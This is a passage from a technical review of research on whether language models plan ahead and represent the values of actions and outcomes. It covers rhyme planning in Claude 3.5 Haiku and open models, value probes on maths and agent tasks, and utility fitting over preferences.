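Designers first train a language model to predict each token of existing texts from the tokens before it. At every position the model computes activations, which later positions can read through attention. A bad prediction at position j can therefore change what the model learns to compute at an earlier position i. The model uses the same weights θ at every position, but if we write θᵢ for the copy used at position i and ℓⱼ for the error at position j, the total gradient is

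Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token, while those with j > i train the model to compute information at position i that helps predict later tokens.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model could compute features that help its later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes features that are expected to help later, even if they are irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained a "myopic" model, leaving out the gradient terms through which the loss at a later position affects the computation at an earlier one. This model can use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching.

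The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers x and usually repeats the current one, but occasionally it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. A two-layer transformer struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and store it. Ordinary training produced this solution even when the sum was required at only 1 per cent of positions, so that about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never needed. The normalised error was 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.10 for the myopic one, while always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

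Pre-caching mattered much less on natural text. For a 124-million-parameter language model with the GPT-2 architecture, the average loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94 per cent of the ordinary model's improvement from using earlier text. Pre-caching became more important as models got larger, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, with 2.8 billion parameters.

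Neither kind of preparation requires a model to rank outcomes. In this training, the next token always comes from the text, whatever the model predicted, so the model cannot make later predictions easier by choosing a convenient word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning may strengthen it because the model must continue from its own output. Reinforcement learning can also score the finished text, which could encourage a model to represent which endings are better.

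### "Rabbit" or "habit"

The best-known example of planning in text comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme, and these activated the features for both words. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining the sound and the subject of the poem only when it reached the last word.

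The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated other features that respond just before phrases such as "like a", and these helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the grammar of the line as well as its ending. They also suppressed both candidates and injected "green", a feature from another poem, but this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

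In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the features.

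Lindsey and colleagues take the two active candidates as a sign that the model considers alternatives, and conclude that it uses its goals to select "goal-maximizing behavior". The experiment shows that the model represents two possible endings and that the one it selects affects the whole line, but not why it tends to select "rabbit". Like a network that imitates chess players, it may only have learned how often each choice occurs. The strengths of the two features would then order the endings by likelihood, without any evaluation of either line.

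When researchers injected "green", Haiku wrote a line that leads naturally to it, even though "green" does not rhyme with "light". A model that compared finished couplets should have rejected the word, which hints that Haiku was pursuing a given target rather than choosing the best one. However, the altered activations stay at the line break while the model writes and can influence every later word. The Sokoban network recovered from bad plans once researchers stopped imposing them, but the Haiku experiment left the altered activations in place throughout the line.

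A revaluation test would be more informative. If the prompt also banned animals from the poem, "habit" should become a stronger candidate than "rabbit" at the line break, even though "carrot" would still suggest "rabbit". If the model still favored "rabbit", that would be good evidence of mere retrieval. A switch to "habit" would be less conclusive, because the model might have a rule that suppresses banned words.

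The prompt sets the goal, as it did for the maze transformers, so the model's representation of that goal does not show that it prefers rhyming text.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found the planned words with an attribution graph, a map of the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units (the features) are easier to interpret because only a few are active at a time. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Each active feature becomes a node in the graph. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

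A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can trace an output back to the features and words that contributed most.

The substitute does not fully reproduce the original, and for Haiku its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. The graph includes the missing part as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but nobody can interpret. Researchers then prune the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

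Some of the omissions could hide a comparison between candidates. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved from the line break to a later word but not why the model attended to the line break. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, for instance, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but doesn't show how the model recognised that option as correct. By default, the graph includes only active features, so it would leave out a rhyme that the model had considered and suppressed. A single cross-layer feature can also stand in for a chain of steps, so a longer process might look like simple retrieval.

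The interventions avoid much of this problem because the researchers carried them out on Haiku itself. They are good evidence that the planned words affect the line, but they begin after the candidates have appeared, so they cannot show how the model selected those candidates.

### Planning and improvising in open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Their definition of planning requires a feature to meet two conditions. First, it must encode a future token, meaning that it directly promotes a word that appears later in the output. Second, it must influence the path to that word. Subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the next token and at least one other token before the later word, and must also remove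 that word.

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nothing in the model met both conditions. Gemma improvised the rhyme, which Haiku would have planned. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues from the sound and from phrases like "had to grab" seem to have combined.

Nainani and colleagues found a mixture of planning and improvisation on 60 programming problems that the model could solve. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature that promotes "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1" and failed the test.

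This example satisfies the definition, but closing the bracket early would have removed the "1" regardless of what the feature represented. The earliest such feature was also in the model's first layer, after too little computation for much comparison of possible programs. A learned association between the task's wording and the digit would be enough to explain the feature.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning similarly. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word. If a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", this is not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next anyway.

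One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an" because the answer is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Features for the coming noun were active before the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, while multiplying them by five corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that a linear map from the activations before the article can forecast the model's predictions for the word after the article, with top-five agreement of around 90 per cent in the best layers.

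Hanna and Ameisen found similar features when the model completed "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", which depends on the answer being 1. This makes it less likely that the model simply treats "an accountant" as one long word. Smaller models could work out the answer and still write "there are 1 dog". The models that succeed adapt an earlier word to a later one, but each prompt pushes them towards one particular answer, so the task gives them no reason to rank several.

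Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen-3 models did little of it. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the largest model found a rhyme for about 60 per cent of them. It usually began the second line without a planned ending, then attended back to the first line near the end to retrieve the sound it had to match. When the researchers replaced the features for this sound with those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead into it any better than the original words did. In a few couplets, the largest model planned a short phrase, such as "in the night", but not the whole line.

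Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, then added it at the end of a first line to change the rhyme of the second. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance. In steered lines, the models chose the new rhyme at similar rates, so steering had also changed the words before the rhyme.

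The two findings are compatible. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where it can supply a rhyme whatever the second line contains, so their test could miss slight preparation. Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test, but it would also count preparation that occurs only in the last few words. In Gemma-2-9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme affected word choice mostly towards the end of the line.

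All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers. Changing a word's activations in those layers is almost like changing the word in the prompt, so this response is weak evidence of a plan. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence, because a line break has no sound of its own.

### A plan at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the line break with the first word of the second line in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes at each position to predict the rhyming word that the model would later write. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break did clearly better. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

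They then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They replaced the activations at one position with those from a couplet whose first line ends differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows the percentage of second lines that followed the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
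|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

None of the 11 smaller models exceeded 7 per cent at the line break. So only Gemma-3-27B had what Ma and Rui call a causally active planning site there. The other large models encoded the rhyme at the line break but still relied on the last word of the first line. Size alone does not explain this difference, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

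In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, mainly through five attention heads. Patching only the path through these heads produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when all the activations at the line break were replaced in the best single layer. These figures are uncertain because they come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate in the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, as well as in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

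The patching result shows that Gemma-3-27B stores the sound of the rhyme at the line break, but not that it has selected particular words by then, as Haiku had, or that it ranks them. A model that has stored "-ight" at the line break can still select between "night" and "light" at the end of the next line.

### Continuations the model does not write

To compare candidates, a model has to represent some that it does not end up writing. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in path-finding and other tasks. They compressed the models' activations into a small set of codes and measured how much information different codes shared. The models retained information about correct continuations that they did not use, and the amount varied with task difficulty and model quality. But if the prompt describes all the available paths, this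 information could come from the prompt, and a model can retain two paths without ranking them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat shared information as a direct measure of planning.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, explains how a probe can seem to find an unchosen path when it has only detected the chosen one and identified the other by elimination. Sion's first probe for unchosen paths was 2.0 per cent accurate on matched pairs of problems, compared with 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. A second experiment ruled out elimination by changing which of two unchosen options led further while keeping the choice the same. The probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not significantly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. These null results apply only to the probes Sion used.

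Rhyming is a poor test of whether a model compares candidates, because many words meet the goal about equally well and there is no exact standard for the best one. Tasks in which some actions succeed and others fail allow a more direct test, because researchers can check whether a readout of eventual success ranks the actions correctly.

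## Language models: expected success of candidate actions

When a language model works on a maths problem with a known answer, researchers can estimate its chance of success from any point by letting it continue many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This estimates the state value of the text so far, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the researchers first force a particular next token or action, the same procedure estimates that action's value. They can train probes to predict either quantity from the activations, but a state value alone does not rank the possible next steps.

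### Predicting success on a whole problem

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign that language models compute values. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt and found internal features that closely matched temporal-difference errors, the corrections that update a value estimate. Interventions on these features indicated that they help compute both the errors and the action values, although the model had only learned to predict text.

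Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for state values in models that solve problems step by step. They trained a small neural network as a probe, using temporal-difference learning on activations from the models' answers, and applied it at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it rates a problem the model goes on to solve above one the model goes on to fail. Guessing scores 0.5. After they removed the probe's least important inputs, it predicted success about as well as before from less than 1 per cent of the activation vector's coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

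The probes' average AUC was 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Question length, which can be measured without a probe, scored 0.62. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks (0.77 against 0.71 on the maths benchmark MATH500). The comparison is also slightly biased towards the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues report results for them at the pruning level that worked best.

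Length predicts success because longer questions tend to be harder. A probe could also use any other sign of difficulty, such as the topic or the size of the numbers, to predict the model's success without detecting any assessment of what the model might do.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons matter by setting them to zero in one layer at a time. In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, this lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered the model's scores by between 16 and 40 percentage points on three reasoning benchmarks but hardly changed its scores on two tests of factual recall.

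The damage seems too severe to be explained by the loss of a value estimate. A model that could no longer judge its chances of success might choose worse approaches, but it should still be able to do arithmetic. Accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent in layer 5, which suggests that these coordinates do something more basic. A general disturbance could also harm reasoning more than recall, because a worked solution is much longer than a factual answer and has more places to go wrong. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and warn that a probe trained on other answers might select different coordinates, and that the selected ones may overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large.

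### Why difficulty is not a ranking

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a success probe to train models. In the policy-gradient method that Turner discusses, the reward R sets the size of each change to the weights. To make training less noisy, most current versions replace R with R − b(x), where the baseline b(x) is an estimate of the expected reward on the prompt x. A correct answer then counts for 0.1 on a problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time, and for 0.8 on one that it solves 20 per cent of the time.

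The baseline is usually the average reward of many answers to the same prompt, or it comes from a second model, the critic, which is about as large as the model being trained. Choi and colleagues replaced both with a linear probe on the model's own activations, together with a measure of how uncertain the model was about each token. The model writes two answers to every prompt, and the probe computes the baseline for each answer from the activations of the other, because computing a baseline from the answer it applies to would bias training. With this precaution, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.1 per cent on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7 per cent without it and 49.3 per cent with a separate critic.

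A linear probe that can replace a full-sized critic is good evidence that the activations contain information about expected reward. But Choi and colleagues train the probe to predict how well the model does on a prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. They subtract this quantity because it does not favour one answer over another.

A probe's outputs can therefore correlate strongly with success rates without showing which of two steps is better. For example, an easy problem might offer two next steps with success rates of 90 and 80 per cent, and a hard one two steps with rates of 30 and 20 per cent. A probe that outputs 85 for both steps in the easy problem and 25 for both in the hard one has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, but it does not rank the steps within either problem. To find out whether a model represents an ordering of its options, researchers have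 to compare options that start from the same point.

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success, which they estimated by sampling continuations before and after the paragraph. They called the probe's most important inputs dopamine neurons, after brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. In a search experiment, they had models write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted change. This solved 72.3 per cent of MATH500 problems on average over three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when they kept a version at random.

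All four versions belong to the same problem, so the problem's difficulty cannot explain the gain. However, the probe is applied to a paragraph that the model has already written. It may detect a mistake in the text, such as a wrong sum, even if the model does not represent the outcome that the paragraph will lead to.

### The value of the next token

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, compared options that were single tokens. They used 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B had solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one attempt at each problem, they picked a point where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token. The candidates were all the tokens the model gave a probability of at least 1 per cent, about five per problem.

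For each candidate t after the text x, Yang and colleagues added the token, sampled 128 continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer, v(x, t). They then subtracted the average for the whole set of candidates, C(x):

Δv(x, t) = v(x, t) − (1/|C(x)|) Σ v(x, t′), with t′ running over C(x)

If three candidates lead to the right answer 40, 45 and 53 per cent of the time, their values relative to their average are −6, −1 and +7 points. Candidates with rates of 10, 15 and 23 per cent in a harder problem have the same relative values, so detecting a problem's difficulty does not help a probe predict them.

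The best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points on average. Part of this difference is noise, because a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 4.4 points with 128 samples, and taking the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates exaggerates the gap. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which the candidates had equal true values, and every simulation showed less variation than their data. Some of the differences must be real, but the true average gap is probably smaller than 7.3 points.

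They trained linear probes on 2 to 256 coordinates of the activations at the candidate's position, then tested them on pairs of candidates from problems not used in training. The two candidates in each pair came from the same problem, and their measured values differed by at least 8 points. The table gives the ranking scores (AUC in per cent), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Candidates ranked by | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
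|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probability for the token | 50.9 | 48.2 | 50.9 |
| A probe on the token's embedding | 52.2 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| The best probe on activations | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

The embedding is the vector that represents a token before the model combines it with any context. A probe on the embedding could learn that some words tend to help wherever they occur. The activation probes do better than the embedding probe, so they seem to detect something about how a token fits the particular solution. The model's own probabilities are almost unrelated to success at these points.

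The signal is weak, though. If Qwen3-1.7B always took the candidate that the best probe ranked first, its chance of success would be on average 3.2 points below that of the best candidate, compared with 3.6 points below for a random choice. Yang and colleagues also selected the best probe from several hundred combinations of layer, activation type and number of coordinates using the same scores they report, which probably inflates the results. Their control with shuffled values scored about 50, as expected, but they did not repeat the selection for it.

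A more independent check gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues took coordinates that had worked well and tested them at points in the same problems where the model was less uncertain. The model's own probabilities scored 54.9 at these points. Two coordinates from layer 17 did better, at 57.3, but four from that layer scored only 52.2, and the four from layer 9 that had done best in the main test scored 47.6. Noise in the measured values lowers all the scores, so the activations may contain a better ranking than these scores indicate.

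Another problem is that these probes read what the model computes after it has received a candidate as input, but the model has to choose the token before that. Comparing candidates this way amounts to one step of search outside the network, like running Leela's value head on the position after each move. Yang and colleagues therefore tried another probe, which multiplies each coordinate of the activations just before the choice by the matching coordinate of the vector that the model uses to score a candidate token. This probe scored about 59, so some information about the ranking seems to be available in time for the choice.

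Finally, they fitted a probe on 400 problems and used it to choose tokens while Qwen3-1.7B attempted the other 100. At up to 64 uncertain points per attempt, a program added the candidate token that the probe scored highest. The model reached the right answer in 54.5 per cent of continuations, compared with 50.2 per cent under ordinary sampling, a gain of 4.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). Choosing among the same candidates at random gave 51.8 per cent, so the probe's ranking may account for only 2.7 points of the gain. As in the chess programs of Ruoss and colleagues, the program that picks the token supplies the preference for high values, so the result shows that the ranking is useful but not that the model itself uses it.

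### Agents in a grid and a shop

Most single tokens make little difference to the final answer. *Represented but Not Used* studies actions with larger consequences. It reports that language-model agents often choose the worse action while a probe on their activations identifies the better one. The study covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments.

In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 board with hidden obstacles. It sees the four squares next to it, and its prompt lists every square it has seen so far. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal in 12.6 per cent of runs, compared with 58.1 per cent for the larger one and 54.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. A common failure was going back and forth between the same squares, which the smaller Qwen model did at least once in 81.2 per cent of runs.

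The researchers defined the value of a move a in Grid as

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the square the move leads to, g is the goal and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map the agent has seen so far. Squares it has not seen count as free. An agent is therefore not wrong to walk towards an obstacle it could not have known about. This excludes most of what the successor to Arghal and colleagues' study calls loss from uncertainty.

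WebShop is a simulated online shop. The agent receives a request, such as a media player with certain features for less than $340, then searches, clicks on products and buys one. The reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the purchase matches the request. WebShop has no map from which to calculate values, so the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by running the agent 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards. They compared the product that the agent would normally click with one or two others that it often clicked when they sampled its choices at random.

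The value of a click therefore depends on what the agent does afterwards. Clicking on a well-matched product can have a low value if the agent tends to leave the page without buying. This happens often enough to matter, since the larger Qwen model bought something in only 51.5 per cent of runs and earned less than the smaller one.

In Grid, a linear probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts the values of all four moves. In WebShop, the probe reads the activations at each product's identifier in the list of available clicks and predicts which of two products has the higher value. In both cases, the model has not yet begun its answer. The table shows the percentage of tested states in which the policy and the probe each picked the better action.

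| Environment | Model | Policy right | Probe right | Policy wrong, probe right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2 | 98.2 | 34.2 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3 | 99.7 | 37.5 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 84.3 | 43.9 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9 | 80.2 | 39.8 |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2 | 82.3 | 39.8 |

The opposite mismatch, with the policy right and the probe wrong, occurred in at most 1.8 per cent of Grid states and 8.3 to 12.7 per cent of WebShop states. The researchers call the gap value-policy dissociation.

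The WebShop figures cover only states in which the agent's sampled choices varied, so it had no firm preference, and they count any measured difference in value, however small. They therefore don't measure how often such agents make mistakes in general. Under these conditions it is unsurprising that the policy was right only about half the time, and some of its errors may have lost almost no value. It is more striking that the probe could rank the same products correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

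### Does the network rank the moves, or does the probe?

The Grid probe is almost perfect, but the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the values. The activations also contain the map. For the two larger models, a linear probe correctly classified 96 to 98 per cent of squares as free, blocked or unseen, compared with about 61 per cent from guessing the most common label for each square. The network may have computed how good each move is, or it may only have stored the map, its position and the goal, which the probe then combined into a ranking.

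To rule out the second possibility, the researchers compared the probe with Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal if there were no obstacles. The probe still ranked the moves correctly when a known obstacle forced a detour and Manhattan distance was misleading. They conclude that the model computes values internally.

One of their own examples shows why this baseline is too weak. The agent is at [1, 1], the goal is at [1, 4], and the square directly above the agent is blocked. Going left or right leaves a path of 4 steps, and going down leaves one of 6. Manhattan distance ranks the blocked square first, and it treats left, right and down as equally good. Now consider a simple rule that scores each move by how far away the goal is in that direction and subtracts 10 if the next square is blocked:

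| Move | Distance left on the known map | Manhattan distance | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Blocked | 2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Left | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Down | 6 | 4 | −3 |

The simple rule ranks all four moves correctly without tracing any path. It is a weighted sum of facts written in the prompt (the coordinates of the agent and the goal, and whether each neighbouring square is blocked), so a linear probe can compute it. A probe could therefore beat Manhattan distance in such a state even if the network had stored only these facts.

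The rule fails when the obstacle is further away, such as when a free square leads into a dead end, so it may not explain an accuracy of 98 per cent or more. A second result is harder to explain this way. A linear probe on the same activations could estimate the distance to the goal from every free square on the board, including squares the agent could not reach in one move. Where obstacles forced a detour, its errors were much smaller than those of Manhattan distance. This suggests that the network has begun to convert the map into distances. Fitting the same probes to the contents of the prompt, and to an untrained copy of the network, would show how much of this conversion the network has done.

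The Grid probe is also limited because it has a separate set of weights for each direction of movement. It could succeed even if the network represented "up is blocked" and "the goal is to the right" in unrelated ways. The WebShop probe is better in this respect because it applies the same weights to every product and still works on new ones. We would expect this if the network scored its options on a common scale.

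That scale might just be how well a product's description matches the request. The researchers compared the probe with TF-IDF, a standard measure of text similarity that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. TF-IDF was a strong baseline, and a language model can also recognise matches in meaning between different words. Better matches usually earn more reward, so a match score could serve as a recalled value, although it would not involve look-ahead. It would then rank outcomes much as a chess player ranks positions by counting pieces.

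### Steering towards the better action

To test whether the model uses the values the probe reads to choose actions, the researchers changed the activations along the probe's direction just enough to produce the desired reading. This had little effect on the policy, whichever layer they changed. Larger changes in the same direction, as large as those made by the method described next, worked in some layers but not consistently across tasks.

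A probe may read a quantity along a different direction from the one in which the network's activations change when that quantity changes. Suppose a network stores a value in two coordinates, one of them noisy, and its later layers use only the noisy one. A probe trained to predict the value would rely mainly on the clean coordinate. Changing that coordinate would change the probe's reading but not the network's choice.

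The researchers therefore learned a direction from natural differences in value. In Grid, they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other, and recorded the change in the decoded values, Δv, and in the activations, Δh. In WebShop, they used the differences between two products on the same page. They then fitted a matrix B that predicts the change in activations from the change in values, by minimising

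Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where λ keeps the entries of B small. Multiplying B by a desired change in value gives the change to make to the activations. They call the method Natural Value Transport.

Its effects were more consistent, especially in the later layers. Larger changes made the preferred action more likely, while random changes of the same size and changes based on shuffled data did not reliably do so. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

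It is less clear that the direction represents value. Marking a square as blocked changes how good a move is, but it also changes what the network represents about that square and which move it is about to make. In the late layers, where the method works best, much of the difference in activations between two such prompts may reflect the upcoming move. The researchers note that changing the prompt this way may alter more than value information.

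Researchers could test whether steering merely pushes the model towards a particular move by raising the represented value of one square and having the model approach it from either side, as in the two-room problem with the rooms swapped. The present method does not allow this because its instructions refer to moves, not places.

The researchers also combined the probe and the steering method during whole runs. The probe selected an action, and steering pushed the model towards it. On 100 new Grid maps, success rose from 14 to 30 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, from 59 to 68 per cent for the larger one and from 58 to 64 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. With so few maps, the two smaller gains could be partly due to chance. A program also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the valid move that the probe rated highest, which may have contributed to the gains. In WebShop,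 the average reward rose by between 0.03 and 0.09.

Even with steering, the smaller Qwen model failed on 70 per cent of the maps, although the probe had identified the best move in nearly all the states it was tested on. The researchers changed the model's activations instead of letting the probe choose every move because they wanted to see whether this would change the model's own choices. Steering changed 24 per cent of this model's decisions.

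### Whether the values go unused

*Represented but Not Used* claims that the agent represents a ranking of moves and that it doesn't use this ranking. The first claim depends on how much of the ranking the network computes, rather than the probe. If the probe assembles the ranking from a stored map, the agent has the information to find the better move but has not represented it as better. Its mistakes would then come from a failure to evaluate the moves, which is the explanation the researchers want to exclude. The evidence for a real value-policy dissociation is stronger in Leela's forgotten puzzles, because the better move ranks first when researchers apply the network's own policy head to an earlier layer.

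The weak effect of steering along the probe's direction does not establish the second claim, since the network might read the same values from a different direction. The policy's errors do not establish it either. In Grid, all three models chose the best move more often than a random choice among four moves usually would, so they must use some of the relevant information. They may weigh it against other tendencies, such as repeating an earlier action. The paper concludes only that models do not use value information reliably.

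Some of the loss could also occur after the point where the probe reads the activations. The Grid prompt requires the coordinates of the next square rather than a direction, so a model could select "right" and still increase the wrong coordinate. GPT-OSS-20B also writes some reasoning before it answers, which may lead it to reject the move that ranked highest at the end of the prompt. Repeating the probe at each later token would show whether the ranking persists until the model writes the wrong square and, if not, when it disappears.

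The most direct test of whether the agent uses the decoded ranking would be to remove it from the activations in states where the agent chooses well, and compare the effect with that of a control change of equal size. The steering experiments only add to the activations, so they cannot show whether the agent normally depends on the ranking already there.

Even a ranking that passed this test would reflect the task's standard of success, because the model is told to find the shortest path or the best-matching product. Researchers who look for preference vectors want to know what a model favours when the task leaves the choice open.

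## Language models: preferences over tasks and outcomes

When a task has no standard of success, researchers can only find out which option a language model favours by letting it choose. They offer it many pairs of options, several times each, and summarise its choices by giving each option a number, called its utility. As with the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these numbers can describe the choices without existing inside the model.

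### Fitting utilities to choices

A model may choose differently when it gets the same question twice. The usual method, a Thurstonian model, therefore gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single one. It treats the utility of option x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and assumes that the model picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, then

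P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the model of monkeys choosing juice.

Suppose every option has a variance of 0.5, so that the denominator is 1, and a language model picks a kayak over a horse 79 per cent of the time and a horse over $10 84 per cent of the time. The kayak's mean is then 0.8 above the horse's, and the horse's is 1.0 above that of the $10. The fit predicts that the model will pick the kayak over the $10 with probability Φ(1.8), or 96 per cent. If the model usually picked the $10 over the kayak, no means and variances could fit all three results. Researchers can therefore test a fit on pairs they left out of it.

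Adding the same number to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so these utilities have no natural zero. A positive utility shows only that an option ranks above some others, not that the model represents it as good.

### Choices among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes. A short text described each outcome, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. The researchers asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order.

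Larger models made more coherent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the utilities behave as expected utility theory requires. They offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. This also held when the models had to supply the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning.

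Another test used 20 short processes in which two starting situations could each lead to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending has a reward of 1 and the bad ending 0, a situation that leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time has a value of 0.7. Larger models' utilities came closer to fitting such a value function. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when working hard made a promotion less likely.

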